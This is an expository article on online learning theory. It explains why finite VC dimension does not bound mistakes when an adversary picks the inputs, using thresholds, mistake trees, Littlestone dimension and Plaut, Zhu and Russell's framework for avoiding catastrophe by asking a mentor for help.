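# Why finite VC dimension does not bound catastrophic mistakes in online learning

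## What is a catastrophic mistake in online learning, and what does VC dimension measure?

The VC dimension of a class of yes/no rules measures how many different patterns of answers the rules can produce on the same inputs. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who found around 1970 that it determines which classes a learner can learn from random examples. When it is finite, a learner with enough random examples will rarely be wrong on further inputs from the same source. But VC dimension does not limit the total number of errors the learner makes, and it does not measure how much harm one error does.

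For most uses of machine learning, people care about the error rate. A rate of 1 in 10,000 looks very good, and over 100,000 rounds it gives 10 expected mistakes. Ten misfiled messages hardly matter if the learner sorts e-mail, but even one mistake may be too many if it drives a vehicle or reads X-rays.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm. Their examples range from bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle, so the definition does not depend on the size of the harm. A catastrophic mistake is therefore a wrong action whose harm the learner cannot repair by acting well later. Most learning theory rules out such mistakes by assumption. Some models assume that actions do not affect later inputs, others that no action is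 irreversible, and others that the environment resets at the start of every episode. Under any of these assumptions, a learner can try every action and keep what works, but this approach is unsafe when an untried action may be fatal.

### The protocol

Online learning runs over T rounds. In each round, the learner receives an input and picks an action. If it has a mentor, it may instead query this supervisor, who shows the action they would take on the current input. The round ends with whatever feedback the setting provides. Nearly everything below uses two actions, 0 and 1, so picking an action amounts to guessing a yes/no label.

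Online learning has no initial training phase. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains this with a papaya buyer who has to judge each fruit by its looks before biting into it. Each papaya is a test first and a training example only afterwards, so mistakes made while still learning count in full.

The learner starts out knowing a class of rules, and in the realizable case some rule in the class labels every input correctly. Without an assumption of this kind, no cap on mistakes is possible, because an adversary can present the same input every round, wait for the guess and declare the opposite label correct.

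The learner can get feedback in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal for safety. In the standard setting, which the papaya example uses, the learner sees the correct label at the end of every round, whatever it did, so it gets some information from a mistake. In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, the learner finds out the right action only by sending a query. If it acts on its own and gets it wrong, it learns nothing from the error and may repeat it on the next similar input. It also never sees how risky its action was, because, they argue, in real life one observes whether a catastrophe happened but hardly ever how probable it was.

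When the learner queries the mentor, it gets the same result as the mentor would. It could therefore match the mentor perfectly by asking every round, which would defeat the purpose of having a learner. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by requiring the number of queries to be sublinear in the number of rounds T, so that the fraction of rounds with a query goes to zero.

### From counting mistakes to the chance of survival

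The simplest goal in online learning is a mistake bound, a number B such that the learner makes at most B mistakes on any sequence, however long, that some rule in the class labels correctly.

If no such cap exists, or if no rule in the class is perfect, theorists use regret, which is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best single rule in the class, chosen in hindsight. In the realizable case, the best rule makes no mistakes, so regret equals the learner's mistake count. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For example, a learner that makes √T mistakes in the realizable case has sublinear regret. It makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, so its total grows tenfold while its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

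Plaut and colleagues replace the count with a probability. In their model, an action's payoff is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Payoffs range from 0 for an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe to 1 for a harmless one. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs over all T rounds is the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. The risks in different rounds need not be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on survival so far.

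In the ten-mistake example, if correct actions are safe and each mistake carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the learner survives with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. At a 50% risk per mistake, the chance of survival drops to about 1 in 1,000. If every mistake is fatal, the learner must make none. If errors occur independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000 rounds, the chance of making none in 100,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

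For this reason, Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret, which means the total shortfall against the mentor over all T rounds must go to zero as T grows. The calculation below shows how much stricter this is than sublinear regret. It assumes a perfectly safe mentor and a learner that runs the same small risk in each of T = 10,000 rounds.

| Risk per round | Risks added up | Chance of surviving the run | What happens as T grows |
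|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T, or 1% | 100 | about 2 in 10⁴⁴ | regret is sublinear, survival goes to 0 |
| 1/T, or 0.01% | 1 | 37% | regret stays at about 1, survival stays near 37% |
| 1/(T√T), or 0.0001% | 0.01 | 99% | regret is subconstant, survival goes to 100% |

If each of T rounds carries an independent 1/T risk of a catastrophic mistake, the risk per round approaches zero as T grows, but nearly two-thirds of runs still include at least one such mistake.

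Regret is formally defined as the logarithm of the mentor's product of payoffs minus the logarithm of the learner's, so with a perfectly safe mentor, a regret of r on a given run corresponds to a survival chance of e⁻ʳ. A single payoff of 0 makes the learner's regret infinite. To keep the definition usable, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's payoff never falls below some fixed positive number. The plain difference between the two products would be a weaker measure, because it goes to zero for every learner, however bad, if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues also treat ordinary additive regret, the mentor's sum of payoffs minus the learner's, and show that it is tightly related to the logarithmic version in their setting.

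All of this measures the learner against the mentor, and a learner that matches a reckless mentor is also reckless. Plaut and colleagues accept this. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, perhaps nobody should build the application.

The difficulty of achieving subconstant regret depends on how much payoff the learner loses with each mistake. Suppose the mentor's action always has payoff 1 and any other action has payoff 0. Expected additive regret is then the expected number of mistakes, so for it to approach zero, the learner must make no mistakes at all in almost every run. The requirement is weaker if most mistakes lose little payoff, and Plaut and colleagues ensure this by assuming that similar inputs carry similar risk.

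### Shattering and VC dimension

A rule's answers on a finite set of inputs form a string of 0s and 1s. A class of rules shatters the set if every possible string comes from some rule in the class, which means all four strings for two inputs and all eight for three. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. To prove that the dimension is d, one must find a set of d inputs that the class shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1 inputs.

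Three small classes carry most of the argument from here on.

A *threshold* is a rule on the line that answers 1 at and above some point and 0 below it. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put the 1s below the cut instead, which makes no real difference.) The class of thresholds shatters any single input c, because the threshold at c answers 1 there and any higher threshold answers 0. It cannot shatter two inputs, because any threshold that answers 1 on the lower input also answers 1 on the higher one. Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1.

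An *interval rule* answers 1 inside one interval on the line and 0 outside it. Daga and Ramu note in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) that alarms in monitoring systems often work this way, going off when a reading falls inside a band. On the inputs 1 and 2, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 gives the string 10, the interval from 1.5 to 2.5 gives 01, the interval from 0.5 to 2.5 gives 11, and an interval containing neither input gives 00. No interval gives 101 on three inputs in increasing order, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Daga and Ramu, who work with finitely many points, add the empty interval to the class so that it includes the rule that always answers 0.

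A *singleton rule* outputs 1 on exactly one input. The class used here also contains the rule that always outputs 0, so the learner cannot assume that any input has the label 1. The class has VC dimension 1 because its rules can produce either label on a single input, but no rule outputs 1 on two different inputs.

These classes produce only a small fraction of the possible strings. Ten inputs allow 1,024 strings of 0s and 1s, of which thresholds produce 11, singletons with the always-0 rule also produce 11, and intervals, counting the empty one, produce 56. By a lemma that Sauer, Shelah and Perles each proved, a class of VC dimension d produces at most as many strings on m inputs as there are ways to choose d or fewer of those inputs. All three classes reach this bound exactly. For a fixed d, the bound grows only as a power of m, whereas the number of possible strings doubles with each extra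 input.

The number of rules in a class is a poor guide to its VC dimension, and so is the number of adjustable parameters. There are infinitely many thresholds, but the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single parameter θ, whose rules answer 1 wherever sin(θx) is positive. There are arbitrarily large sets of inputs on which some choice of θ produces any given string of answers, so the VC dimension is infinite.

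Shattering matters for learning from random examples because the correct labels on half of a shattered set do not narrow down the labels on the other half. Whatever labels the other half has, some rule in the class fits both halves, so the learner can only guess. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David build their chapter around the theorem that a learner can reach a low error rate from random examples, with high probability and whatever their distribution, exactly when the VC dimension of the class is finite.

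To define VC dimension, we fix a set of inputs and then go through the possible ways to label them. The definition involves no rounds, and nobody picks the next input after seeing the learner's last answer.

### Where the inputs come from

In online learning somebody may do exactly that, and results therefore depend heavily on how the sequence of inputs arises.

*Independent random* inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which the learner need not know. The theorem about VC dimension assumes inputs of this kind.

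*Adversarial* inputs are at the other extreme. An adversary can choose them in any way, including in response to the learner's past behaviour, as when a spammer rewords a message until it gets through the filter. The adversary need not be a person or have bad intentions. A guarantee for adversarial inputs holds for every sequence, so it covers any process the designer failed to foresee.

*Smoothed* inputs lie in between. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution, again with full knowledge of the past, and the input is drawn at random from it. No distribution may put more than 1/σ times the baseline probability on any set, where σ is a number between 0 and 1 and the baseline in Plaut and colleagues' model is the uniform distribution. If the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and σ is 0.1, the adversary can confine the input to a region of length 0.1 but no shorter, so it cannot force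 the input to be one exact point. The input lands in any given stretch of length 0.001 with a probability of at most 1%. When σ is 1, the adversary can choose only the uniform distribution, and as σ shrinks towards 0 it can target inputs more and more precisely.

Independent inputs are not automatically smoothed. If a fixed distribution always returns the same number, the draws are independent but violate the smoothness limit for every σ. This hardly matters for learning, because a learner can avoid all further mistakes once it has seen that number's label. But an adversarial sequence has no fixed distribution on which to measure the error rate that finite VC dimension keeps low.

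## How can a sequence of inputs force a mistake on every round with a simple threshold?

Thresholds are the simplest class that has a low VC dimension but allows an unlimited number of mistakes. If the cut can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the VC dimension is 1, yet an adversary who chooses the inputs can make any deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) wrong in every round, for any number of rounds. The learner sees the correct label after each guess, and some threshold in the class agrees with all of these labels.

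Plaut and colleagues cite this standard example from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Example 21.4), which arranges the inputs as a branching tree. Sutherland and Hu (2025) describe the adversary's moves in detail in their university lecture notes, *Online Learning*.

### The bisecting adversary

The adversary tracks the largest input labeled 0 so far and the smallest input labeled 1, using 0 and 1 as the initial values. A threshold that fits every label must lie above the first number and no higher than the second. In each round, the adversary presents the midpoint, waits for the learner's guess and declares the opposite label. The midpoint then replaces one of the two numbers, which halves the interval of possible thresholds.

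| Round | Input | Learner's guess | Declared label | Thresholds still possible | Length of that stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | above 0.5, up to 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 | above 0.625, up to 0.75 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0 | above 0.6875, up to 0.75 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | 0 | 1 | above 0.6875, up to 0.71875 | 1/32 |

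The guesses in this run are arbitrary. A learner that always guessed 0 would have seen 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, each labeled 1, and would also have been wrong in all five rounds.

A threshold at 0.7 produces all five labels in the table. The upper end of the remaining stretch is always a threshold that fits, because it answers 1 at that point and above and 0 at every input below it. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives a short proof based on this fact, using the most recent input with label 1 as the threshold, or 1 if no input has had that label yet. The adversary can therefore force T mistakes in T rounds, for every finite T. An infinite sequence can leave no threshold that fits. If one input gets the label 0 and all later ones get 1, the stretch shrinks toward a point that already has the label 0. The learner still has no finite mistake bound, because such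 a bound must hold for finite sequences of every length.

In the version of the game in *Private PAC Learning may be Harder than Online Learning* (2024), the adversary must fix the correct rule before the first round, rather than settle on a threshold after hearing the guesses. It can still force a mistake on every round against a deterministic learner, because it can work out the learner's guesses in advance. The adversary simulates all the rounds, finds a threshold, such as 0.7, that makes every guess wrong, and commits to it. When the real game starts, the learner receives the same inputs and makes the same wrong guesses.

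The learner is still locating the threshold quite precisely. After 20 rounds, the stretch where the threshold could still be is shorter than one millionth. If further inputs came uniformly at random from the numbers between 0 and 1, any threshold that fits the labels so far would have an error rate below one in a million. The learner has been wrong all 20 times because every input fell in the stretch where it did not yet know the answer.

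### Randomized learners and a sequence fixed in advance

A learner can make itself harder to predict by flipping coins. In the usual model of such learners, which *Understanding Machine Learning* also uses, the adversary may know the learner's strategy and all its past coin flips, but it must choose the label without knowing the current flip, so it can no longer guarantee a mistake in every round.

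It can still make every guess a coin toss. Before the game, the adversary draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and it then presents the midpoints that close in on this threshold. The labels follow from the threshold's binary digits. The first digit is 1 if the threshold lies in the upper half of the line and 0 if it lies in the lower half, the second digit does the same within that half, and so on. The number 0.7 begins 0.10110 in binary. A threshold in the upper half gives the midpoint the label 0, so each label is the next digit flipped, and the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 give the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 in the table. (In the textbook, where the 1s lie below the cut, each label is simply the next digit.)

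The binary digits of a uniformly random number are independent fair coin flips, so the digits already seen don't help the learner predict the next one. A learner that guesses 1 with probability 0.9 is wrong with probability 0.9 if the label is 0 and 0.1 if the label is 1, which averages to 1/2. Any other probability gives the same average. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is therefore T/2 for every learner. Since this is an average over thresholds, each learner has at least one threshold on which its expected number of mistakes is at least T/2.

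Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, apply the same argument to any class for which the adversary can find such a tree of inputs. They also point out that an adversary cannot force more than T/2 expected mistakes, because a learner that guesses at random makes T/2 mistakes in expectation. On the bisecting sequence, then, no randomized learner does better in expectation than random guessing. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) gives a version in which the adversary first reveals the labels of 0 and 1, then moves left or right by ever smaller steps, choosing each label by a coin flip. The expected number of mistakes is again T/2.

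With an expected mistake rate of one half, the learner is very unlikely to avoid mistakes for long. The probability that it labels 20 midpoints in a row correctly is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If each mistake has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, each round has a 5% chance, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe for 100 rounds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

In this version the adversary never sees the learner's guesses. The threshold it draws determines every input and label, so it could fix the whole sequence before anyone had built the learner. Hiding the learner's behaviour from the outside world is therefore no defence. The same sequence can also arise without an adversary. An engineer who searches for the pressure at which a valve fails by halving the range after every test would present a learner with exactly these inputs. Allowing the learner to query a mentor in a vanishing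 fraction of rounds does not change the chance of a mistake at the midpoints where it does not ask.

### Why VC dimension does not register the problem

Thresholds cannot shatter two inputs, so if the first input is 0.5, then for any second input, at least one of the two possible labels for 0.5 determines the second input's label.

The adversary doesn't need such an input because it picks the second input after the first label is known. If the first label is 0, it presents 0.75, and if the first label is 1, it presents 0.25. In each case, both labels are still possible for the second input.

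For three rounds, the adversary's plan covers seven inputs: 0.5 for the first round, 0.25 and 0.75 for the second, and 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 for the third. Seven inputs allow 128 strings of labels, and thresholds produce only 8 of them. Shattering the seven inputs would require all 128. The adversary needs only 8, because the learner sees just three of the inputs in any one game, and three labels can come out in 8 ways. Each of the 8 strings that thresholds produce covers one of these games. In general, a plan for T rounds covers 2ᵀ − 1 inputs and requires 2ᵀ strings, which is exactly the number that thresholds produce.

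Between any two numbers there is another, so the plan can run to any depth. The greatest depth a class allows is its Littlestone dimension, which governs mistakes in the worst case and is infinite for thresholds. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses thresholds to show how far this can be from the VC dimension, which governs mistakes on independent random inputs. It gives this gap as the main reason for studying settings between random and worst-case inputs.

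The number of mistakes also depends on who orders the inputs. In self-directed learning, the learner chooses which input to label next. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) finds that, for thresholds, the learner makes 2 mistakes in the worst case when it picks the order, while an adversary who picks it can force infinitely many. The learner can sort a list of inputs, start at the low end and always repeat the last label it saw. It can then be wrong only on its first guess and at the point where the labels change from 0 to 1. The bisecting adversary prevents this strategy by jumping back and forth between inputs on either side of that point.

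### What if inputs have only finite precision?

A fair objection to this example is that the adversary needs a new midpoint in every round, but a real sensor or computer can represent only finitely many.

Suppose the inputs are 1,023 points on a grid. There are then only 1,024 thresholds that behave differently, one starting at each grid point and one above them all. The learner can use the *halving algorithm*, which works for any finite class. It keeps the version space, the set of rules that agree with every label seen so far, and predicts the label that most of these rules give the new input. When the label arrives, it discards every rule that disagrees with that label.

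Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are also wrong and are discarded, so after M mistakes at most 1,024/2ᴹ rules are left. The correct rule is never discarded, so at least one rule always remains, and M cannot exceed 10. For a class of N rules, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

The remaining thresholds always form a single interval, so the learner can store the interval's two ends and check which side of the input contains more of it, without storing 1,024 rules or counting votes. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* gives the algorithm for thresholds as a case in which halving also takes little computation.

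Without the majority vote, a learner can make far more mistakes. Suppose it always uses the highest threshold that fits the labels so far, and the correct threshold is at the lowest grid point. If the adversary presents the grid from top to bottom, the learner answers 0 every time, the label is 1 every time, and it makes 1,023 mistakes instead of 10. The same learner would be acceptable with random examples, where *Understanding Machine Learning* points out that any rule that fits the data is good enough.

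No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes on this grid. Daga and Ramu show that the worst case for c thresholds is exactly log₂ c mistakes, rounded down, and they credit Maass and Turán with the original version of this result. The adversary again halves the set of possible thresholds, this time from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and so on down to 1, and forces a mistake at each of the ten steps. For the best randomized learner, Daga and Ramu's formula gives 5 expected mistakes.

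An input with b bits can take 2ᵇ values, and the limit for that many values is b mistakes. The table shows the worst case for a few sizes and the chance of surviving all the mistakes if correct actions are safe and each mistake carries a 10% risk of catastrophe.

| Different inputs | Mistakes the adversary can force | Chance of surviving them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 10 | 35% |
| 65,536 (16 bits) | 16 | 19% |
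| about 4.3 billion (32 bits) | 32 | 3% |
| about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (64 bits) | 64 | 0.1% |

A similar limit applies on the continuous line if the learner sees the full list of inputs before the first round. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023) study this setting in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, using the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule in advance but has to guess each day whether passport control will be busy. Thresholds can label n different inputs in only n + 1 ways, so a known list acts as a grid, and halving limits the mistakes to log₂(n + 1). Hanneke and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of mistakes in this setting grows like the logarithm of n for every class with finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension.

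To force that many mistakes, the adversary presents the inputs level by level, first 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths. In each level, only one input has a label that earlier labels don't determine, and the adversary gives it the label the learner did not predict. With 1,023 inputs, this makes ten levels and ten mistakes. The random bisecting sequence, by contrast, would cause almost no mistakes if the learner saw it in advance and knew how the adversary had made it. An input of 0.75 after 0.5 shows that the label of 0.5 was 0. Each later input likewise reveals the label before it, so only the last label would remain in doubt. In the ordinary game, the learner sees each input only after predicting the previous label.

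Finite precision reduces an unlimited number of mistakes to a small one, which fully answers the objection for sorting e-mail. Ten mistakes in a million rounds is an error rate of 0.001%, and regret that never exceeds 10 is far better than the goal of sublinear regret. But Plaut and colleagues point out that this goal implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. If the first of the ten mistakes is fatal, the limit of ten does not help. Each extra bit of input precision also adds one mistake to the worst case.

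The halving bound also depends on the learner finding out the correct label after each mistake. In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, the learner gets feedback only from queries, so a mistake does not shrink the version space and the bound no longer holds. Even with full feedback, a deterministic learner can be guaranteed to make no mistakes only if all the rules in the class agree on every input. If two rules disagree on an input, the adversary can present that input first and declare the learner's guess wrong.

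## Which classes limit the number of mistakes on every sequence?

Against thresholds, the adversary can follow a branching plan of any depth, choosing each input based on the labels so far. For many other classes, such plans have a maximum depth. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) proves for finite classes that this maximum depth equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) states the result for infinite classes too and calls the maximum depth the Littlestone dimension.

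### Mistake trees

A mistake tree for a class is a complete binary tree with an input at every branching point. Two edges lead down from each input, one labeled 0 and the other labeled 1, so each path from top to bottom gives a label to every input it passes through. For every path, some rule in the class must give all the labels along it. A tree of depth d has 2ᵈ paths, each with d inputs. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest mistake tree, or infinity if it has mistake trees of every depth. A class with a single rule has dimension 0.

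The adversary's three-round plan against thresholds is a mistake tree of depth 3. The tree starts at 0.5 and moves to a larger point after a label of 0 and a smaller point after a label of 1. For each of its eight paths, some threshold matches all the labels.

| Inputs on the path | Labels | A threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.875 |
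| 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.125 |

Each rule has to give the right labels only on the inputs along its own path. In a depth-3 tree, eight rules give 56 answers on seven inputs, and the tree fixes only 24 of them, three per rule. *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (Hatami and Lalov, 2026) shows such a tree with the other 32 answers set to 0.

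Different paths need different rules, because the rules for any two paths disagree on the input where the paths split. A tree of depth d has 2ᵈ paths, so it needs at least 2ᵈ rules. A class of N rules therefore has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ N.

### Why the dimension equals the worst-case number of mistakes

Suppose a class has a mistake tree of depth d. The adversary presents the input at the top, waits for the learner's guess, declares the opposite label and follows the edge for that label to the next input. After d mistakes it reaches the bottom, and by the definition of the tree, some rule in the class agrees with every label the adversary declared. So no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes. The bisecting adversary plays this strategy on the threshold tree. As with thresholds, randomizing can at best halve the expected number of mistakes, so Ben-David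 and colleagues do not consider the difference between deterministic and randomized learners significant here.

To show that d mistakes are also enough, Littlestone gave a learner called the *Standard Optimal Algorithm*. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps the version space. When an input arrives, it divides the version space into the rules that answer 0 and the rules that answer 1, and predicts the label whose rules have the larger Littlestone dimension. The halving algorithm instead predicts the label with more rules.

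The proof that this works relies on the fact that when a new input splits a version space of dimension d into the rules that answer 0 and the rules that answer 1, at least one of the two groups has dimension d − 1 or less. If both groups had mistake trees of depth d, one could put the new input at the root and one tree under each edge. This would give a tree of depth d + 1 for the whole version space, which contradicts its dimension being d.

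When the learner makes a mistake, the surviving rules are those it predicted against. Their dimension was no larger than the other group's, so it is at most d − 1. Each mistake thus lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one. Correct predictions never raise it, because removing rules cannot create a new tree. After at most d mistakes, the dimension is 0 and only one rule is left, since any two different rules disagree on some input and form a tree of depth 1. That rule is the correct one, so the learner makes no further mistakes.

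### Running the algorithm on singletons

One example is the class containing the singleton rules on an infinite set of inputs and the rule that always answers 0. When the first input arrives, exactly one rule answers 1 on it, and a single rule has dimension 0. The other rules all answer 0 but differ on later inputs, so their dimension is at least 1. The algorithm predicts 0 because the rules giving that answer have the larger dimension.

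If the label is 0, the learner discards one rule and continues in the same way. If the label is 1, it has made a mistake, but only one rule remains, so it makes at most one mistake in total. The Littlestone dimension of the class is exactly 1, because once the first input has the label 1, the label of the second is determined.

The same reasoning covers the class of rules that answer 1 on exactly k inputs. Ben-David and colleagues note that this class has dimension k if there are at least 2k inputs. A learner that answers 0 unless it has already seen that the input's correct answer is 1 makes at most one mistake on each of the k inputs.

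The log₂ N bound is far too high for singletons. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million singleton rules, so the bound allows 20 mistakes. Littlestone points out that the halving algorithm also makes at most one mistake here, but that it is not always optimal. His example is a class of nine rules on eight inputs. Five of the rules each answer 1 on a different single input. The other four all answer 1 on a sixth input, and each gives a different one of the four possible pairs of labels on the last two inputs.

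On the sixth input, five rules answer 0 and four answer 1, so the halving algorithm predicts 0. If the label is 1, the four remaining rules allow any labels on the last two inputs, so the adversary can force two more mistakes, three in total. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 1 because the four rules that answer 1 have Littlestone dimension 2, while the five that answer 0 have dimension 1. If the label is 0, it makes at most one more mistake, and if the label is 1, at most two. It never makes more than two mistakes on this class.

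### The price of an optimal learner

The Standard Optimal Algorithm computes the Littlestone dimension of ever smaller sets of rules to make its predictions. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this computation is hard in general, at least as hard as computing VC dimension, but may be much easier for a particular class.

The class of intervals on a finite grid limits the number of mistakes on every sequence, but the natural learner doesn't always achieve the best limit. This learner answers 0 until it sees its first 1, then finds each end of the interval by halving. On a grid of 1,023 points, the adversary can make the middle point the first 1, which causes one mistake and leaves 512 possible positions for each end. The learner can then make nine more mistakes finding each end, for a total of 19. But the grid has only 523,777 interval rules, counting the empty one, so halving over the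 whole class limits the mistakes to 18. Daga and Ramu found 50,847 grid sizes below 100,000 at which an adversary can force one extra mistake on the natural learner. They also give an optimal learner for intervals whose running time per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. On random inputs, however, it makes more mistakes on average than the natural learner. A designer who expects mostly ordinary inputs might reasonably prefer the natural learner and accept the extra mistake in the worst case.

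The Standard Optimal Algorithm must also be able to make predictions that match no single rule in the class. If we drop the always-0 rule from the singletons, the algorithm still predicts 0 on every new input until it sees a label of 1, and no rule in the smaller class does that. A learner that had to commit to one of the singleton rules before each round could be forced to make mistakes without limit on an infinite set of inputs. An adversary that knew the chosen rule could present the one input on which that rule predicts 1, declare the label 0, and do the same in every round.

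Random choices help such a restricted learner. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) proves that its expected number of mistakes need not grow faster than L log T, where L is the Littlestone dimension and T the number of rounds, and that this rate is the best possible for some classes. The best earlier bound, from 2022, was L log⁶ T. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 (using the natural logarithm) and log⁶ T is about 7 million. Still, the expected number of mistakes can grow with T, whereas the unrestricted algorithm never makes more than L.

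### VC dimension never exceeds Littlestone dimension

If a class shatters d inputs, they form a mistake tree of depth d, with the first input at the top, the second at both points on the next level, the third at all four points below that, and so on. Every path assigns labels to the same d inputs, and the class produces every string of labels on them, so some rule in the class fits each path. Littlestone used this construction to show that the worst-case number of mistakes is at least the VC dimension.

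The construction doesn't work in reverse, because a mistake tree may use different inputs on the same level. The following classes all contain 1,024 rules, so size cannot explain the differences between them.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | log₂ of the number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons and the always-0 rule, on 1,023 inputs | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Thresholds on 1,023 inputs | 1 | 10 | 10 |
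| All possible rules on 10 inputs | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Thresholds have VC dimension 1, but Littlestone used them on ever finer grids to show that the gap between VC dimension and Littlestone dimension can be arbitrarily large. On the continuous line, the gap is infinite. Singletons also have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension stays at 1 even on an infinite set of inputs. The worst case for a class with VC dimension 1 can therefore be anywhere from a single mistake to an unlimited number.

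Littlestone dimension also takes the place of VC dimension in sampling when an adversary chooses the items. If items arrive independently at random, finite VC dimension ensures that a large enough sample gives good estimates of many frequencies at once. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) studies streams in which an adversary sees which items the sampler has kept before choosing the next one. The paper's motivating example is navigation apps, which collect traffic data and then change the traffic by redirecting drivers. A sample of fixed size is enough for such a stream of any length exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, and for some families of VC dimension 1 no fixed size works.

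### Why thresholds are the general obstruction

One might suspect that thresholds are just an unlucky example, and that other classes with infinite Littlestone dimension have that dimension for other reasons. In fact every such class contains thresholds in disguise. A *threshold pattern* of length k consists of k inputs and k rules whose answers form a staircase, as in this pattern of length 4:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
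|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs can be anything, such as four photographs, as long as the class has rules that answer like this when the inputs are put in a suitable order. The rules' answers on other inputs don't matter.

A class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains threshold patterns of every length. The result comes from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, where Saharon Shelah proved it in 1978 without explicit bounds and Wilfrid Hodges later supplied them. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, restate it for learning theory, with logarithms to base 2 rounded down:

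- A class with a Littlestone dimension of at least d contains a threshold pattern of length log₂ d.
- A class that contains a threshold pattern of length d has a Littlestone dimension of at least log₂ d.

The second bound implies that a class of Littlestone dimension L cannot contain a pattern longer than 2^(L+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for L = 10.

Repeatedly splitting a pattern in half produces a mistake tree. In the staircase above, rules 1 and 2 answer 1 on input 2, while rules 3 and 4 answer 0. Input 1 then separates rule 1 from rule 2, and input 3 separates rule 3 from rule 4, so the four rules give a tree of depth 2. In the same way, a pattern of length 1,024 gives a tree of depth 10.

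Going from a tree to a pattern takes more work. Alon, Livni and colleagues use a lemma about colouring. Suppose somebody colours every branching point of a mistake tree of depth 2m − 1 red or blue. Then one can always find a mistake tree of depth m inside it whose branching points all have the same colour. (The smaller tree may skip levels, but it has to follow the same edges.)

We now start with a tree of depth 2ᵏ − 1, pick any rule h in the class, and colour each branching point by the answer h gives on its input. The lemma then yields a smaller tree of depth 2ᵏ⁻¹ on which h always gives the same answer. If that answer is 1, we take the input at the top of the smaller tree and go down the edge labelled 0. The rules below that edge all answer 0 on the top input, and they still have a mistake tree of depth 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1. We repeat the procedure on that tree to build a staircase from these rules.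 Since h answers 1 on every input in the staircase, we can add h as a new first row and the top input as a new first column. If h always answers 0 instead, we go down the edge labelled 1 and add h as the last row and the top input as the last column.

Each repetition adds one input to the staircase and roughly halves the depth of the remaining tree. After k repetitions, the procedure has produced k inputs and k + 1 rules, one more rule than a staircase of length k needs. A dimension of 1,023 guarantees a staircase of length 10, and an infinite dimension guarantees staircases of every length.

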